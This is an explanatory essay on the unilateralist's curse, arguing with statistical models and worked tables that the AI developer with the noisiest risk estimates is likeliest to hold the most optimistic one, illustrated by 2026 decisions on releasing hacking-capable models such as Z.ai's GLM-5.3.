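# Why the noisiest AI developers are likeliest to hold the most optimistic risk estimate

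## Why one optimistic developer can be enough

Several companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) models of similar strength, and each judges for itself how dangerous a model is before releasing it. Some base this judgement on a great deal of testing and others on very little. A statistical argument suggests that when developers judge the same danger with errors of unequal size, the lowest estimate of risk comes from the least reliable developer more often than chance would predict. The argument extends an older and simpler result, the unilateralist's curse, which applies to any group whose members can each act alone in a way that affects everybody.

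A recent case fits this pattern. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for withholding the model from general release. Anthropic instead offered it to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Other developers were not far behind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated multi-step attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios'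 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Then, in August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai warned of the model's skill at exploiting security flaws and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Weights are a model's numerical parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after the release. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a benchmark built around flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

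*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Z.ai's decision alone was enough to let anyone use such a model without registering.

Whether that decision did net harm is disputed. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July defending open weights, but Anthropic did not, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have coped even with an openly released Mythos. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this, though he admitted he was nervous about it. The true value of the release is still unknown, and the developers had to decide without knowing it.

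### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this kind of situation mathematically. It grew out of a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), whose endnotes contain some of the more useful qualifications.

Suppose that N actors can each undertake some initiative, such as publishing a model. Its true value V*, which includes its effects on everyone, may be positive or negative. Nobody knows V*, so each actor estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate exceeds zero. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error d, and the actors' errors are independent of one another.

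If V* is negative, an actor goes ahead wrongly whenever its error lifts the estimate above zero, that is, whenever d is larger than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error comes out at x or below. A given actor then judges correctly with probability F(−V*) and wrongly with probability 1 − F(−V*). The initiative stays untouched only if all N actors judge correctly, which has probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. Therefore:

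P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the initiative has a true value of −1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly judges the initiative to be beneficial 16% of the time. The formula then gives the probability that at least one actor in a group makes this mistake.

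| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

(Bostrom and colleagues say the probability passes 50% at four actors, but the exact value there is 49.9%.) Each actor is just as careful in the bottom row as in the top one, but the group has more chances to produce one large overestimate.

The group stops very harmful initiatives more reliably than mildly harmful ones. With five actors, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time, and one worth −2 goes ahead 11% of the time. The group misses an initiative worth +1 only about once in ten thousand cases, because all five actors would have to underestimate it badly. Individual errors are symmetric, but the group errs mostly toward going ahead because one actor's overestimate can be enough to launch a harmful initiative.

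Economists knew this pattern from auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. When bidders compete for something that is worth the same to all of them, such as the right to drill an oil field, the highest estimate usually wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes the winner as the bidder whose estimate is "the most overly optimistic". Bidders want a bargain for themselves, whereas the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is, but the same arithmetic applies to both. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average tends towards the true value, while the highest tends to move further above it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true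 value among five actors and 1.87 above it among twenty.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that developers' errors are independent. If every developer relied on the same flawed benchmark, their errors would be correlated, and if the errors were identical, five developers would carry the same 16% risk as one. The working paper acknowledges that real actors are likely to have overlapping information. The result also assumes that developers take their own estimates at face value. A developer that allowed for the curse would require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this remedy, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops it with game theory.

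Armstrong accepted the mathematics and asked where it matters in practice. He pointed out that a researcher who wrongly passes a promising drug molecule on to the next stage does little damage, because many later stages test for side effects. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. Publishing weights comes close to the situation he feared, since the developer cannot recall the copies if a later test goes badly.

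### Errors of unequal size

For AI developers, the model's most important simplification is that every actor draws its error from the same distribution F. The model can raise F(−V*) to the power N only if each actor has the same chance of being wrong. The shared distribution also means that each of five actors has a one-in-five chance of holding the highest estimate, and learning which one does reveals nothing about how well that actor judges.

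If the errors differ in size, we would expect the actor with the largest errors to hold the highest estimate more often than its fair share, because a wider bell curve has more of its area far from the centre. We need to define some terms to say how much more often, and when this expectation fails.

An *estimate* here is a developer's judgement of the net value of going ahead. An optimistic estimate is a high one, which means a low estimate of risk when developers agree about the benefits.

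*Noise* is random error, as likely to be too high as too low. A bathroom scale that reads 68, 71 and 71 kilograms for a 70-kilogram person is noisy. The standard deviation measures how widely such readings scatter. *Bias* is error that leans one way on average. A scale whose needle rests two kilograms below zero understates everyone's weight by two kilograms, no matter how many times they step on it.

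A *prior* is what somebody believes before seeing the evidence at hand. A traveller packing for Lisbon in August expects sunshine before she looks at any forecast, and one app showing rain may not change her mind. A *threshold* is the estimate above which somebody goes ahead. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of a dry afternoon, a cyclist with a threshold of 50% will ride, while one with a threshold of 90% will stay at home. Bostrom and colleagues start by giving every actor a threshold of zero.

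A *late entrant* arrives after others have shown that something is possible, and often follows their methods. The second bakery on a street knows that people there buy bread and can copy the first bakery's recipes, but may not know that the first bakery nearly had a fire. In AI, late entrants are developers that reach frontier capability, meaning ability close to that of the strongest models available at the time, after another developer has. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, similar in hacking skill to a model that Anthropic had released in February. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and has since measured shorter ones.

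A late entrant's risk estimate is not noisy by definition, but there are reasons to suspect that noise varies a lot between developers. Suppose that each developer bases its estimate on the average of many separate tests, each with the same amount of random error. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of tests, so a developer with four tests has five times as much noise as one with 100. Real tests overlap, so extra tests help less than this, but they still reduce noise. The best-informed developer may have months of internal use, outside testers, and staff practised at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do so that a test does not understate it. The worst-informed may have only a handful of public benchmarks and little time before launch.

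A late entrant also has evidence that the pioneer lacked. It can read the pioneer's published findings and watch what happens after other developers release similar models, and a developer that used this evidence well might have the least noisy estimate of all. But as Armstrong observed, disasters that almost never happen leave little data, so assessors fall back on theoretical models and reach very different views. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question about existential risk from AI, the median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Noise probably accounts for some of that spread, but biases and differing priors could account for just as much.

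### Three explanations for an optimistic estimate

Bostrom and colleagues cite the historical case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly remarked that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. His remark expressed an optimistic risk estimate, though we can't tell from it how he formed that estimate.

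The optimistic developer may have guessed badly. A person or company prone to random error will sometimes be the most alarmed member of the group and sometimes the most relaxed. Better evidence reduces this kind of error.

He may instead have been an optimist about everything he did. Systematic optimism produces errors in the same direction each time, and more evidence of the same kind does not correct it. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish it from the curse in an endnote to the working paper. If the typical estimate of an action's value is too high, even a lone actor may go ahead with something very harmful, so the mistake does not require a group. They add that a pessimistic bias could partly offset the curse, but suspect this is rare.

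The developer that releases may instead have seen the danger about as clearly as the others did and cared less. Greater willingness to take risks changes the threshold for release, not the risk estimate, so a developer could have an accurate estimate and still be the one that releases. Private gain is an obvious reason for a developer to accept more risk. In another endnote, Bostrom and colleagues observe that when actors pursue their own interests, an initiative can benefit the actor and harm everyone else even if nobody has misjudged anything.

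In one announcement, Z.ai warned of GLM-5.3's hacking skill, promised to release the weights in two weeks, and presented the release as a benefit to defenders. An unlucky overestimate of that benefit would explain the decision, as would a habit of overestimating it or a willingness to accept more danger than Anthropic would. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need the estimate Z.ai made before it decided, the threshold it applied, and a record of how its earlier estimates turned out.

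## How unequal noise decides who is most optimistic

Random error is the simplest of the three explanations because it doesn't require any developer to be habitually optimistic or to care less about danger. Suppose several developers estimate the risk of the same release, and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The developers differ only in their noise, which is the standard deviation of those errors. Suppose also that each developer takes its estimate at face value, although a sensible developer would discount an estimate based on weak evidence. If there are at least three developers, the noisiest is then the most likely to hold the most optimistic estimate.

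### The chance of holding the highest estimate

Developer i has noise σ_i, and its estimate is V* + σ_i z, where z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation 1). Every estimate contains the same true value V*, so the developer with the highest estimate is the one with the highest error, σ_i z.

Suppose that developer i draws a particular z, which makes its error σ_i z. A rival j has a lower error if its own draw falls below σ_i z/σ_j. This happens with probability Φ(σ_i z/σ_j), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw comes out below x. Since the errors are independent, multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that every rival is lower. The last step is to average over all the values that z could take, giving each one the weight φ(z), the height of the bell curve at z:

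P(i is highest) = ∫ φ(z) ∏ Φ(σ_i z/σ_j) dz

The product runs over all of i's rivals.

With a single rival, a developer's chance of being the more optimistic is always 1/2. The difference between two independent normal errors with mean zero is symmetric around zero, however unequal their variances. A developer that has tested for a year is therefore as likely to be the more optimistic as one that has guessed. Similarly, in a study of firms competing to perform best, March (1991) found that a firm's variance has no effect on its chance of winning against one competitor.

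For three developers the integral has an exact solution:

P(1 is highest) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ = σ1²/√((σ1² + σ2²)(σ1² + σ3²))

Here ρ is the correlation between developer 1's lead over developer 2 and its lead over developer 3. Both leads contain developer 1's error, so they tend to rise and fall together, more closely as that error grows relative to the others. If all three developers are equally noisy, ρ is 1/2 and the formula gives one third. If developer 1 has noise of 2 and its rivals have noise of 1, ρ is 4/5 and the formula gives 40%.

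Zhang, Miao and Mao (2026) note in *Asymptotic Probabilities of Attaining the Maximum in Heterogeneous Gaussian Samples* that no comparably simple formula is generally available for four or more developers. A computer can still evaluate the integral. The table gives the chance that one developer holds the highest estimate when all its rivals have noise of 1.

| Noise of the developer | Two rivals | Four rivals | Nine rivals |
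|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| 10 | 48% | 46% | 44% |

Across a row, a developer's chance of being the most optimistic falls as the number of rivals grows, but more slowly than an equal share would. A developer with noise of 2 is the most optimistic 1.2 times as often as an equal share would predict when it has two rivals, and 2.4 times as often when it has nine. March also concluded that, for firms, variance matters more relative to average performance as the field gets larger, and the same is true of estimates. If the developer with noise of 2 also had a bias of −1, a lean towards caution as large as a rival's typical error, it would still be the most optimistic of ten about 12% of the time.

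If a developer has run only four independent tests and each of its four rivals has run 100, its estimate is five times as noisy as theirs. It would hold the highest estimate 42% of the time.

### Why a third developer makes the difference

The noisy developer's wider bell curve cannot fully explain this, because the curve is just as wide when there are only two developers, and then noise doesn't affect which one is likelier to be more optimistic. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014) make this objection about schools in *Leading the field*. Small schools often top the tables of average test scores, and the usual explanation is that averages over few pupils vary more. But if two schools draw their pupils from the same population, the smaller one has only a 50% chance of having the higher average.

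Their proof fills the gap by considering a slight increase in one developer's noise, which pushes its error further from zero. If the error is positive, it rises and may pass a rival's error just above it, but it becomes the highest only if all the other rivals' errors are lower still. If the error is negative, it falls and may drop below a rival's error just beneath it, but it loses first place only if all the other rivals' errors were lower too.

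The bell curve is symmetric, so these near-ties are as common above zero as below it. But the other rivals are more likely to be below a positive number than below a negative one, so the developer gains first place more often than it loses it. When there are only two developers, there are no other rivals, and the gains and losses cancel exactly.

The noisier a developer's estimate, the better its chance of being the most optimistic, so the noisiest developer therefore has the best chance of all. Evans and colleagues point out that, by symmetry, the noisiest competitor also has the best chance of coming last, which is why small schools are over-represented at the bottom of the table too. Statisticians meet the same problem when they list the best hospitals, genes or teachers. *Making the cut* (2013) finds that top lists based on raw estimates contain too many high-variance entries.

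### Likeliest does not mean probable

A lone unreliable developer, however noisy, has at most a 50% chance of being the most optimistic. Its estimate would have to be higher than every rival's, and it is higher than any given rival's exactly half the time. Its errors are as likely to be too low as too high. In the table above, a developer with noise of 10 and four rivals is the most optimistic 46% of the time, the most pessimistic 46% of the time, and in between the remaining 8%.

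When noise is more moderate, the noisiest developer is still the most likely to hold the most optimistic estimate, but it probably doesn't. A developer with noise of 2 and four careful rivals has a 31% chance of being the most optimistic. Each rival has only a 17% chance, but one of the four is the most optimistic 69% of the time.

This changes when there are several noisy developers. Suppose k developers are so noisy that each one's risk estimate is equally likely to land far above or far below those of the careful group. A careful developer can then be the most optimistic only if all k noisy estimates land above, which has a probability of 2^−k. The probability that one of the noisy developers is the most optimistic therefore approaches 1 − 2^−k, which is 75% for two noisy developers, 88% for three and 97% for five. With three, an observer could be fairly confident that the lowest estimate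 came from the noisy group, but would give each of its members only a 29% chance of having produced it.

Adding careful developers does surprisingly little to dilute the effect. One developer with noise of 2 facing a hundred rivals with noise of 1 is still the most optimistic about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% if all were equally noisy. Zhang and colleagues studied very large groups and found that if the noisy and careful groups grow at the same rate, the chance that the highest value comes from the noisy group approaches 100%. The careful group stays competitive only if its size grows roughly as the size of the noisy group raised to the power σ², where σ is the ratio of the two noise levels. With a ratio of 2, the careful group must grow nearly 16-fold each time the noisy group doubles. The theorem describes a limit as both groups become infinitely large, so it gives no usable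 numbers for an industry with a dozen serious developers.

### What optimism reveals about reliability

In practice, an observer is more likely to know who is most optimistic than who is noisiest, so it is often more useful to infer noise from optimism. Suppose she knows that one of five developers has noise of 2 and the other four have noise of 1, but not which one is noisier. She starts by giving each a 20% chance of being the noisy one. When she learns that developer A holds the most optimistic estimate, she raises A's chance to 31%.

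That is weak evidence, and it applies equally to pessimists. The most pessimistic developer also has a 31% chance of being the noisy one, while each of the three in the middle has a 12% chance.

How far the estimate lies from the true value is more informative than its rank. Suppose the true value becomes known and A's estimate was too high by 1, the typical error of a careful developer. Judging from A's error alone, the observer should lower her suspicion from 20% to 15%, because errors of that size are more typical of careful developers. If the estimate was too high by 3, she should raise her suspicion to 79%. Cook, in *Variance matters more than mean in the extremes*, plots a similar case, in which a very large value in either direction most likely came from the source with the higher variance.

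Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, extended this reasoning with a model that Liu and Tsay (2023) describe in *A normative theory of luck*. In the model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself, as when a song becomes popular because it is already popular. People differ less in merit than in how much reinforcement they receive, so the best results tend to come from the strongest reinforcement, and the people with the highest expected merit are those just below the top. In Liu and Tsay's example of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008, acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to get no higher than 40th to 45th place, and the acts with the best prospects were those that had reached places 22 to 30.

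The scatter in that model comes from snowballing luck, not from errors of judgement, so the model does not directly describe risk estimates. But the same inference applies to them: when competitors differ a lot in spread and little in quality, an extreme result is better evidence of wide spread than of unusual quality. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) applies a similar argument to forecasters. It shows with a formal model that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, because someone who makes many wild predictions will get more of the wild ones right.

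An observer learns less from a release than from a risk estimate, since a low threshold for release can also lead a developer to publish. Z.ai's willingness to publish GLM-5.3's weights is therefore only slight evidence that its risk estimate is unreliable, even before allowing for bias.

### From the highest estimate to a decision

Being the most optimistic of five developers matters only if the highest estimate reaches the threshold. In the unilateralist's curse discussed earlier, suppose the threshold is zero and the release has a true value V* of −1. Four careful developers have noise of 0.5, and one noisy developer has noise of 2.

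A careful developer goes ahead wrongly only if its error exceeds two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. For the noisy developer, an error of that size is only half a standard deviation, so it goes ahead wrongly 30.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four careful developers goes ahead is 1 − 0.977^4, or 8.8%. Adding the noisy developer raises that chance to 36.9%, whereas adding a fifth careful developer would raise it only to 10.9%. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from the added developer's noise rather than the size of the group.

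The noisy developer is among those that go ahead in 84% of the cases in which anybody does, but it holds the highest of the five estimates only 40% of the time. The figures differ because when a careful developer is the most optimistic, its estimate is usually still below the threshold of zero, so nobody goes ahead. An observer who sees only harmful releases will therefore find the noisy developer involved in most of them.

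This concentration depends on how harmful the release is.

| True value of the release | Chance that someone goes ahead, four careful developers | The same with the noisy developer added | How often the noisy developer is among those that go ahead, when anyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.9% | 70.0% | 57% |
| −1 | 8.8% | 36.9% | 84% |
| −2 | 0.01% | 15.9% | over 99% |

When the harm is mild, careful developers often misjudge it too, because small mistakes are common. When the harm is serious, the noisy developer is practically the only one that could make a large enough error to release. The bottom row also applies if V* is −1 and all five developers raise their threshold from 0 to 1, since the gap between the truth and the threshold is then 2 as well. The higher threshold more than halves the chance of a harmful release, but the developer that still goes ahead is almost always the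 noisy one.

Noise makes a developer's decisions depend less on the facts, which moves its chance of releasing a model towards 1/2, so bad releases become more likely and good ones less likely. For a release worth −1, the chance is 2% with noise of 0.5, 16% with noise of 1, 31% with noise of 2 and 46% with noise of 10. For a release worth +1, the corresponding figures are 98%, 84%, 69% and 54%. A developer with extremely noisy estimates turns down nearly as many good releases as bad ones.

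Wrongly rejecting a project does little harm when any one of five developers can go ahead, because another almost certainly will, but it does a lot of harm when the project needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and one of their examples is the veto held by each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. If each of the five developers could veto a release worth +1, at least one would block it 36.9% of the time, the same rate at which at least one would go ahead with a release worth −1 when no one has a veto.

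Which group a selection process favours also depends on how demanding its threshold is. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) examines a selector that ignores group membership when choosing candidates from two groups, one of which it can assess less precisely. When it selects fewer than half of the candidates, it takes many more from the less precisely assessed group, and when it selects more than half, the pattern reverses. By the same reasoning, developers with noisier risk estimates are over-represented among those that release models most of their peers would hold back, and under-represented among those that release models nearly everyone considers safe.

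### One developer judging many projects

The calculations so far involve several developers judging one project. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, study a single evaluator judging many projects of differing true value, and how the quality of the approved projects changes as the evaluator's noise grows. The effect depends on which of two rules the evaluator follows.

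Under a fixed selection rate, the evaluator approves a set share of projects, like a developer that has committed to a certain number of launches a year and picks the ones that look best. Lu and Smits prove that in this case, for any standard of quality, reducing noise never lowers the share of approved projects that meet it. This holds for any distribution of true values and errors, even if the errors are related to the true values.

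Under a fixed threshold, the evaluator approves every project whose estimate exceeds a set value, so the number approved varies. Lu and Smits measure the harm from noise by adding up the evaluator's mistakes, each weighted by how far the project's true value lies from the threshold, and show that this total never falls as noise grows. Yet the average value of the approved projects can rise. If most projects deserve approval, extra noise removes more projects from the approved group than it adds, and many of those removed were only just good enough, so losing them raises the average.

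For normal distributions with errors unrelated to true value, this happens only if a noise-free evaluator would approve more than about 80% of projects. For an evaluator that would approve 85% without noise, their formulas imply that the average value of approved projects is highest when the noise is about 0.72 times the spread of true values. That average is only slightly higher than without noise (0.284 standard deviations above the average project, against 0.274), while the total net gain from all approvals is about 5% lower.

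Worse judgement can therefore make a developer's record of releases look slightly better, as long as nobody counts the good projects it abandoned. Lu and Smits add that a difference between two groups in the average value of what they select does not by itself show whether the groups differ in noise, in thresholds or in the underlying value of their projects.

### Shared errors, skewed errors and heavy tails

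Real developers' errors are probably neither independent nor normal. Suppose first that all five developers share part of their error because they rely on the same flawed benchmark. The benchmark shifts every estimate by the same amount, so the order stays the same and the noisiest developer is the most optimistic as often as before. But the shared error does change the chance that anyone goes ahead. With four careful developers, one noisy developer and a release worth −1, a shared error of +1 makes each developer's estimate average zero. Each developer then has an even chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does rises from 36.9% to 97%. A shared error of −1 instead lowers that chance to 15.9%.

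Errors that only some developers share affect the order of the estimates. If four careful developers commission the same outside testers and pool their findings while the noisy developer works alone, in the extreme case the four arrive at identical estimates. The noisy developer's estimate then has only one other value to compare with, so it is the most optimistic half the time, whatever its noise. If the noisy developer has twice the noise of each careful one, its chance of being the most optimistic rises from 31% with independent errors to 50%. Pooling evidence may make the careful developers more accurate, but it also leaves fewer independent chances for one of them to be more optimistic than the noisy developer.

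The results also hold for some distributions other than the bell curve. Evans and colleagues show that the noisiest competitor is still the most likely to come first under any symmetric distribution with a density, if the competitors' errors differ only in scale. The errors need not be symmetric, as long as they are independent and each is at least as likely to push a competitor towards first place as away from it. Errors that mostly push the other way can reverse the result. If errors could only understate the value of a release, the noisiest developer would usually be the most pessimistic. With errors of the same size as before, a developer with noise of 2 and two rivals with noise of 1 would have an 18% chance of being the most optimistic, compared with 40% under the bell curve. If errors could only overstate the value, its chance would be 59%.

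Skewed errors can have a similar effect without any bias. Suppose a developer's tests overlook a minor danger 80% of the time, making its estimate too high by 1, and raise a serious false alarm the other 20% of the time, making it too low by 4. These errors average zero. Against rivals with very little noise, though, this developer is the most optimistic 80% of the time, because the limit on its chances is now the probability that its error is positive, instead of one half. With the skew reversed, it would be the most optimistic only 20% of the time, but its estimate would be too high by 4 in those cases. March observed that as the number of competitors grows, the chance of finishing first depends increasingly on the right-hand tail of the distribution, which describes unusually high results.

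In small groups, heavy tails, meaning more frequent extreme errors than a normal distribution produces, can make a developer less likely than its rivals to hold the most optimistic estimate. Take a developer whose errors have a standard deviation of one third 90% of the time and 3 the other 10%. Its overall standard deviation is 1, the same as that of rivals with normal errors. It is the most optimistic 28% of the time against two such rivals and 4% of the time against nine, below its equal shares of 33% and 10%, because its estimates are usually too close to the truth to come first. Its rare large errors give it an advantage only in a much larger field. With 99 rivals, it comes first about 2% of the time, double its equal share.

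The standard deviation therefore only partly predicts who will be the most optimistic, and it is even worse at predicting who might do serious harm. For a release worth −1, a developer with heavy-tailed errors goes ahead 4% of the time and one with normal errors 16% of the time. But for a release worth −3, the developer with heavy-tailed errors goes ahead about once in 63 cases and the one with normal errors about once in 740.

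## What changes when developers discount weak evidence

In the calculations so far, each developer took its estimate at face value, however little evidence it had. A developer that knew its evidence was weak would instead stay close to its prior, and only one with strong evidence would have reason to move far from it. If developers reason like this, very optimistic estimates should come from the best-informed developers rather than the noisiest.

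### How far an estimate should move

Suppose that before any testing a developer expects releases of a certain kind to be worth μ on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of τ around that average. Its tests then produce a raw estimate x with noise σ. If the prior and the noise both follow normal distributions, the most accurate way to combine them is:

discounted estimate = μ + w(x − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

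The developer should move its estimate from the prior toward the raw estimate by a fraction w of the distance between them. This weight is one half when the noise equals the spread of the prior, and it approaches zero as the noise grows.

Raw estimates vary across many releases because the true values vary and because of noise, so their spread is √(τ² + σ²), which rises as noise increases. Discounting multiplies that spread by w, giving τ²/√(τ² + σ²), which falls as noise increases. The table uses a prior spread of 1.

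| Noise | Weight on the evidence | Spread of raw estimates | Spread of discounted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.05 | 0.10 |

The raw estimates of a developer with noise of 2 vary twice as much as those of a developer with noise of 0.5, but after both developers discount for noise, the noisier developer's estimates vary half as much as the other's.

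Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out what this reversal does to maps. Their main example was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Officials had measured it in 274 counties in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, sampling between 1 and 261 homes in each. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 1.0 among homes within a county and 0.7 among county averages. Gelman and Price kept the real sample sizes but supposed that the counties' true levels varied at random. Any link between a county's sample size and how it appeared on the map would then be an artefact of the method.

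They asked how often a county would appear on a map of the highest 10%. Let k be the distance from the overall average to the cut-off, measured in units of τ, and let r be σ²/τ², where σ is the noise in a county's average. The two probabilities differ only in where the square root goes:

P(raw average passes) = Φ(−k/√(1 + r))

P(discounted average passes) = Φ(−k√(1 + r))

To highlight a tenth of the counties, Gelman and Price needed a cutoff k of 1.468 for raw averages and 1.132 for discounted ones. At those cutoffs, a county with one sampled home is highlighted 20% of the time on the raw map and 2% of the time on the discounted map. The county with 261 sampled homes is highlighted 7% of the time on the raw map and 13% on the discounted one. The two maps are about equally likely to highlight a county with six or seven sampled homes.

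They repeated the exercise for deaths from kidney and ureter cancer across the whole country, where the average county had 80,000 people. The counties highlighted using raw rates would average 16,000 people, and those highlighted using discounted rates would average 190,000.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* compares a selector who ignores noise with one who correctly discounts noisy assessments. In one illustration, candidates' true quality has a spread of 1, and the selector assesses 40% of candidates with noise of 3 and the rest with noise of 0.2. If 15% of all candidates can be accepted, the selector who ignores noise accepts about 30% of the noisy group and 5% of the other. The one who discounts accepts between 1% and 2% of the noisy group and 24% of the other, which raises the average quality of those accepted from 0.70 to 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

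### One release judged by several developers

Both examples support the objection, but each county has its own radon level and each candidate has their own quality, whereas developers judging the same kind of model are all estimating a single true value, V*. This difference changes who ends up the most optimistic.

In the earlier example, four careful developers have noise of 0.5 and one noisy developer has noise of 2. If all five have a prior centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and the release is worth −1, the careful developers' estimates average −0.8 after discounting, because their evidence moves them most of the way to the true value. The noisy developer's estimate averages only −0.2, because its weak evidence barely moves it from the prior. Both kinds of estimate scatter around their averages by 0.4. The noisy developer now holds the most optimistic estimate 65% of the time, compared with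 40% when nobody discounts.

The result reverses for a release worth +1. The careful developers recognise that the release is good while the noisy one remains mildly optimistic, so the noisy one is the most optimistic only 2% of the time. Averaged over all the releases the prior allows, it is the most optimistic 30% of the time, still above the 20% expected if all developers were equally likely to be.

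So the objection is right about estimates far from the prior. If a developer that discounts properly says a release is very beneficial, it probably has good evidence. But when a release is harmful and most of the group can tell, the most optimistic developer will often be the one that learned too little to change its mind. Its estimate may be unremarkable and stand out only because the others are lower.

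Discounting doesn't always change the decision. In this example the prior and the threshold are both 0, so discounting shrinks the noisy developer's estimate without changing its sign, and the developer goes ahead with the harmful release 31% of the time either way.

### Which way the prior leans

Discounting does change decisions when the prior lies above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a developer that discounts goes ahead if its raw estimate exceeds −(σ²/τ²)μ. If the prior spread is 1 and the noise is 2, the multiplier σ²/τ² is 4, so a developer with a mildly optimistic prior of +0.5 goes ahead if its raw estimate exceeds −2. If the noise is 0.5, the multiplier is ¼, and the same developer goes ahead only if its raw estimate exceeds −0.125.

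The table gives the chance of going ahead with a release worth −1.

| Noise | Trusts its raw estimate | Discounts towards a prior of +0.5 | Discounts towards a prior of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| 10 | 46% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

A careful developer makes almost the same decisions in all three columns, because its evidence outweighs its initial belief, or prior. The noisy developer's decisions depend mostly on its prior. Discounting more than doubles its chance of releasing something harmful if that prior is optimistic, but with a pessimistic prior the chance never rises above 8%, however noisy the developer is.

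In the group of five, at least one developer goes ahead 37% of the time if nobody discounts. This rises to 74% if all five share the optimistic prior and falls to 11% if they share the pessimistic one. The noisy developer's prior accounts for most of that difference. If the noisy developer has the optimistic prior and the four careful developers have the pessimistic one, at least one goes ahead 71% of the time. With the priors swapped, the figure is 21%.

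Discounting is still the right policy when the prior is right. Suppose that releases of this kind are worth +0.5 on average, with a spread of 1. A developer with noise of 2 then gains an average of 0.47 per candidate release if it trusts its raw estimates, 0.50 if it skips the tests and releases everything, and 0.53 if it discounts. In this case the release worth −1 is an unlucky exception, and an honest developer with poor evidence will usually miss it.

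Discounting weak evidence causes trouble when the prior is wrong. If releases are actually worth −0.5 on average and the developer still believes +0.5, it loses 0.23 per candidate release by discounting, but would lose only 0.03 by trusting its raw estimates. Discounting has then replaced random error with bias, which more testing of the same poor quality will correct only slowly.

The source of the prior therefore matters. Gelman and Price took theirs from the data, since 274 counties and 5,677 homes are enough to estimate what a typical county looks like and how much counties differ. A developer has no comparable set of past releases whose true value it knows. Years of AI models that caused no catastrophe may be little evidence that the next release is safe, because those models were weaker and the next one may have new abilities.

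A developer that worries about severe harm could also go ahead with a release only if the chance that it is worth less than −1 is below 1%, rather than whenever it is worth more than 0 on average. Weak evidence leaves a wide range of possibilities open, so this rule makes the noisy developer more cautious than the careful one. With the optimistic prior of +0.5, the noisy developer's chance of going ahead with the release worth −1 drops from 69% to 1%, compared with 3% for a careful developer that follows the same rule. But its chance of publishing a release worth +1 also drops, from 93% to 11%, while the careful developer's chance is 98%. Under this rule, a developer that wants to release more models has a reason to gather better evidence.

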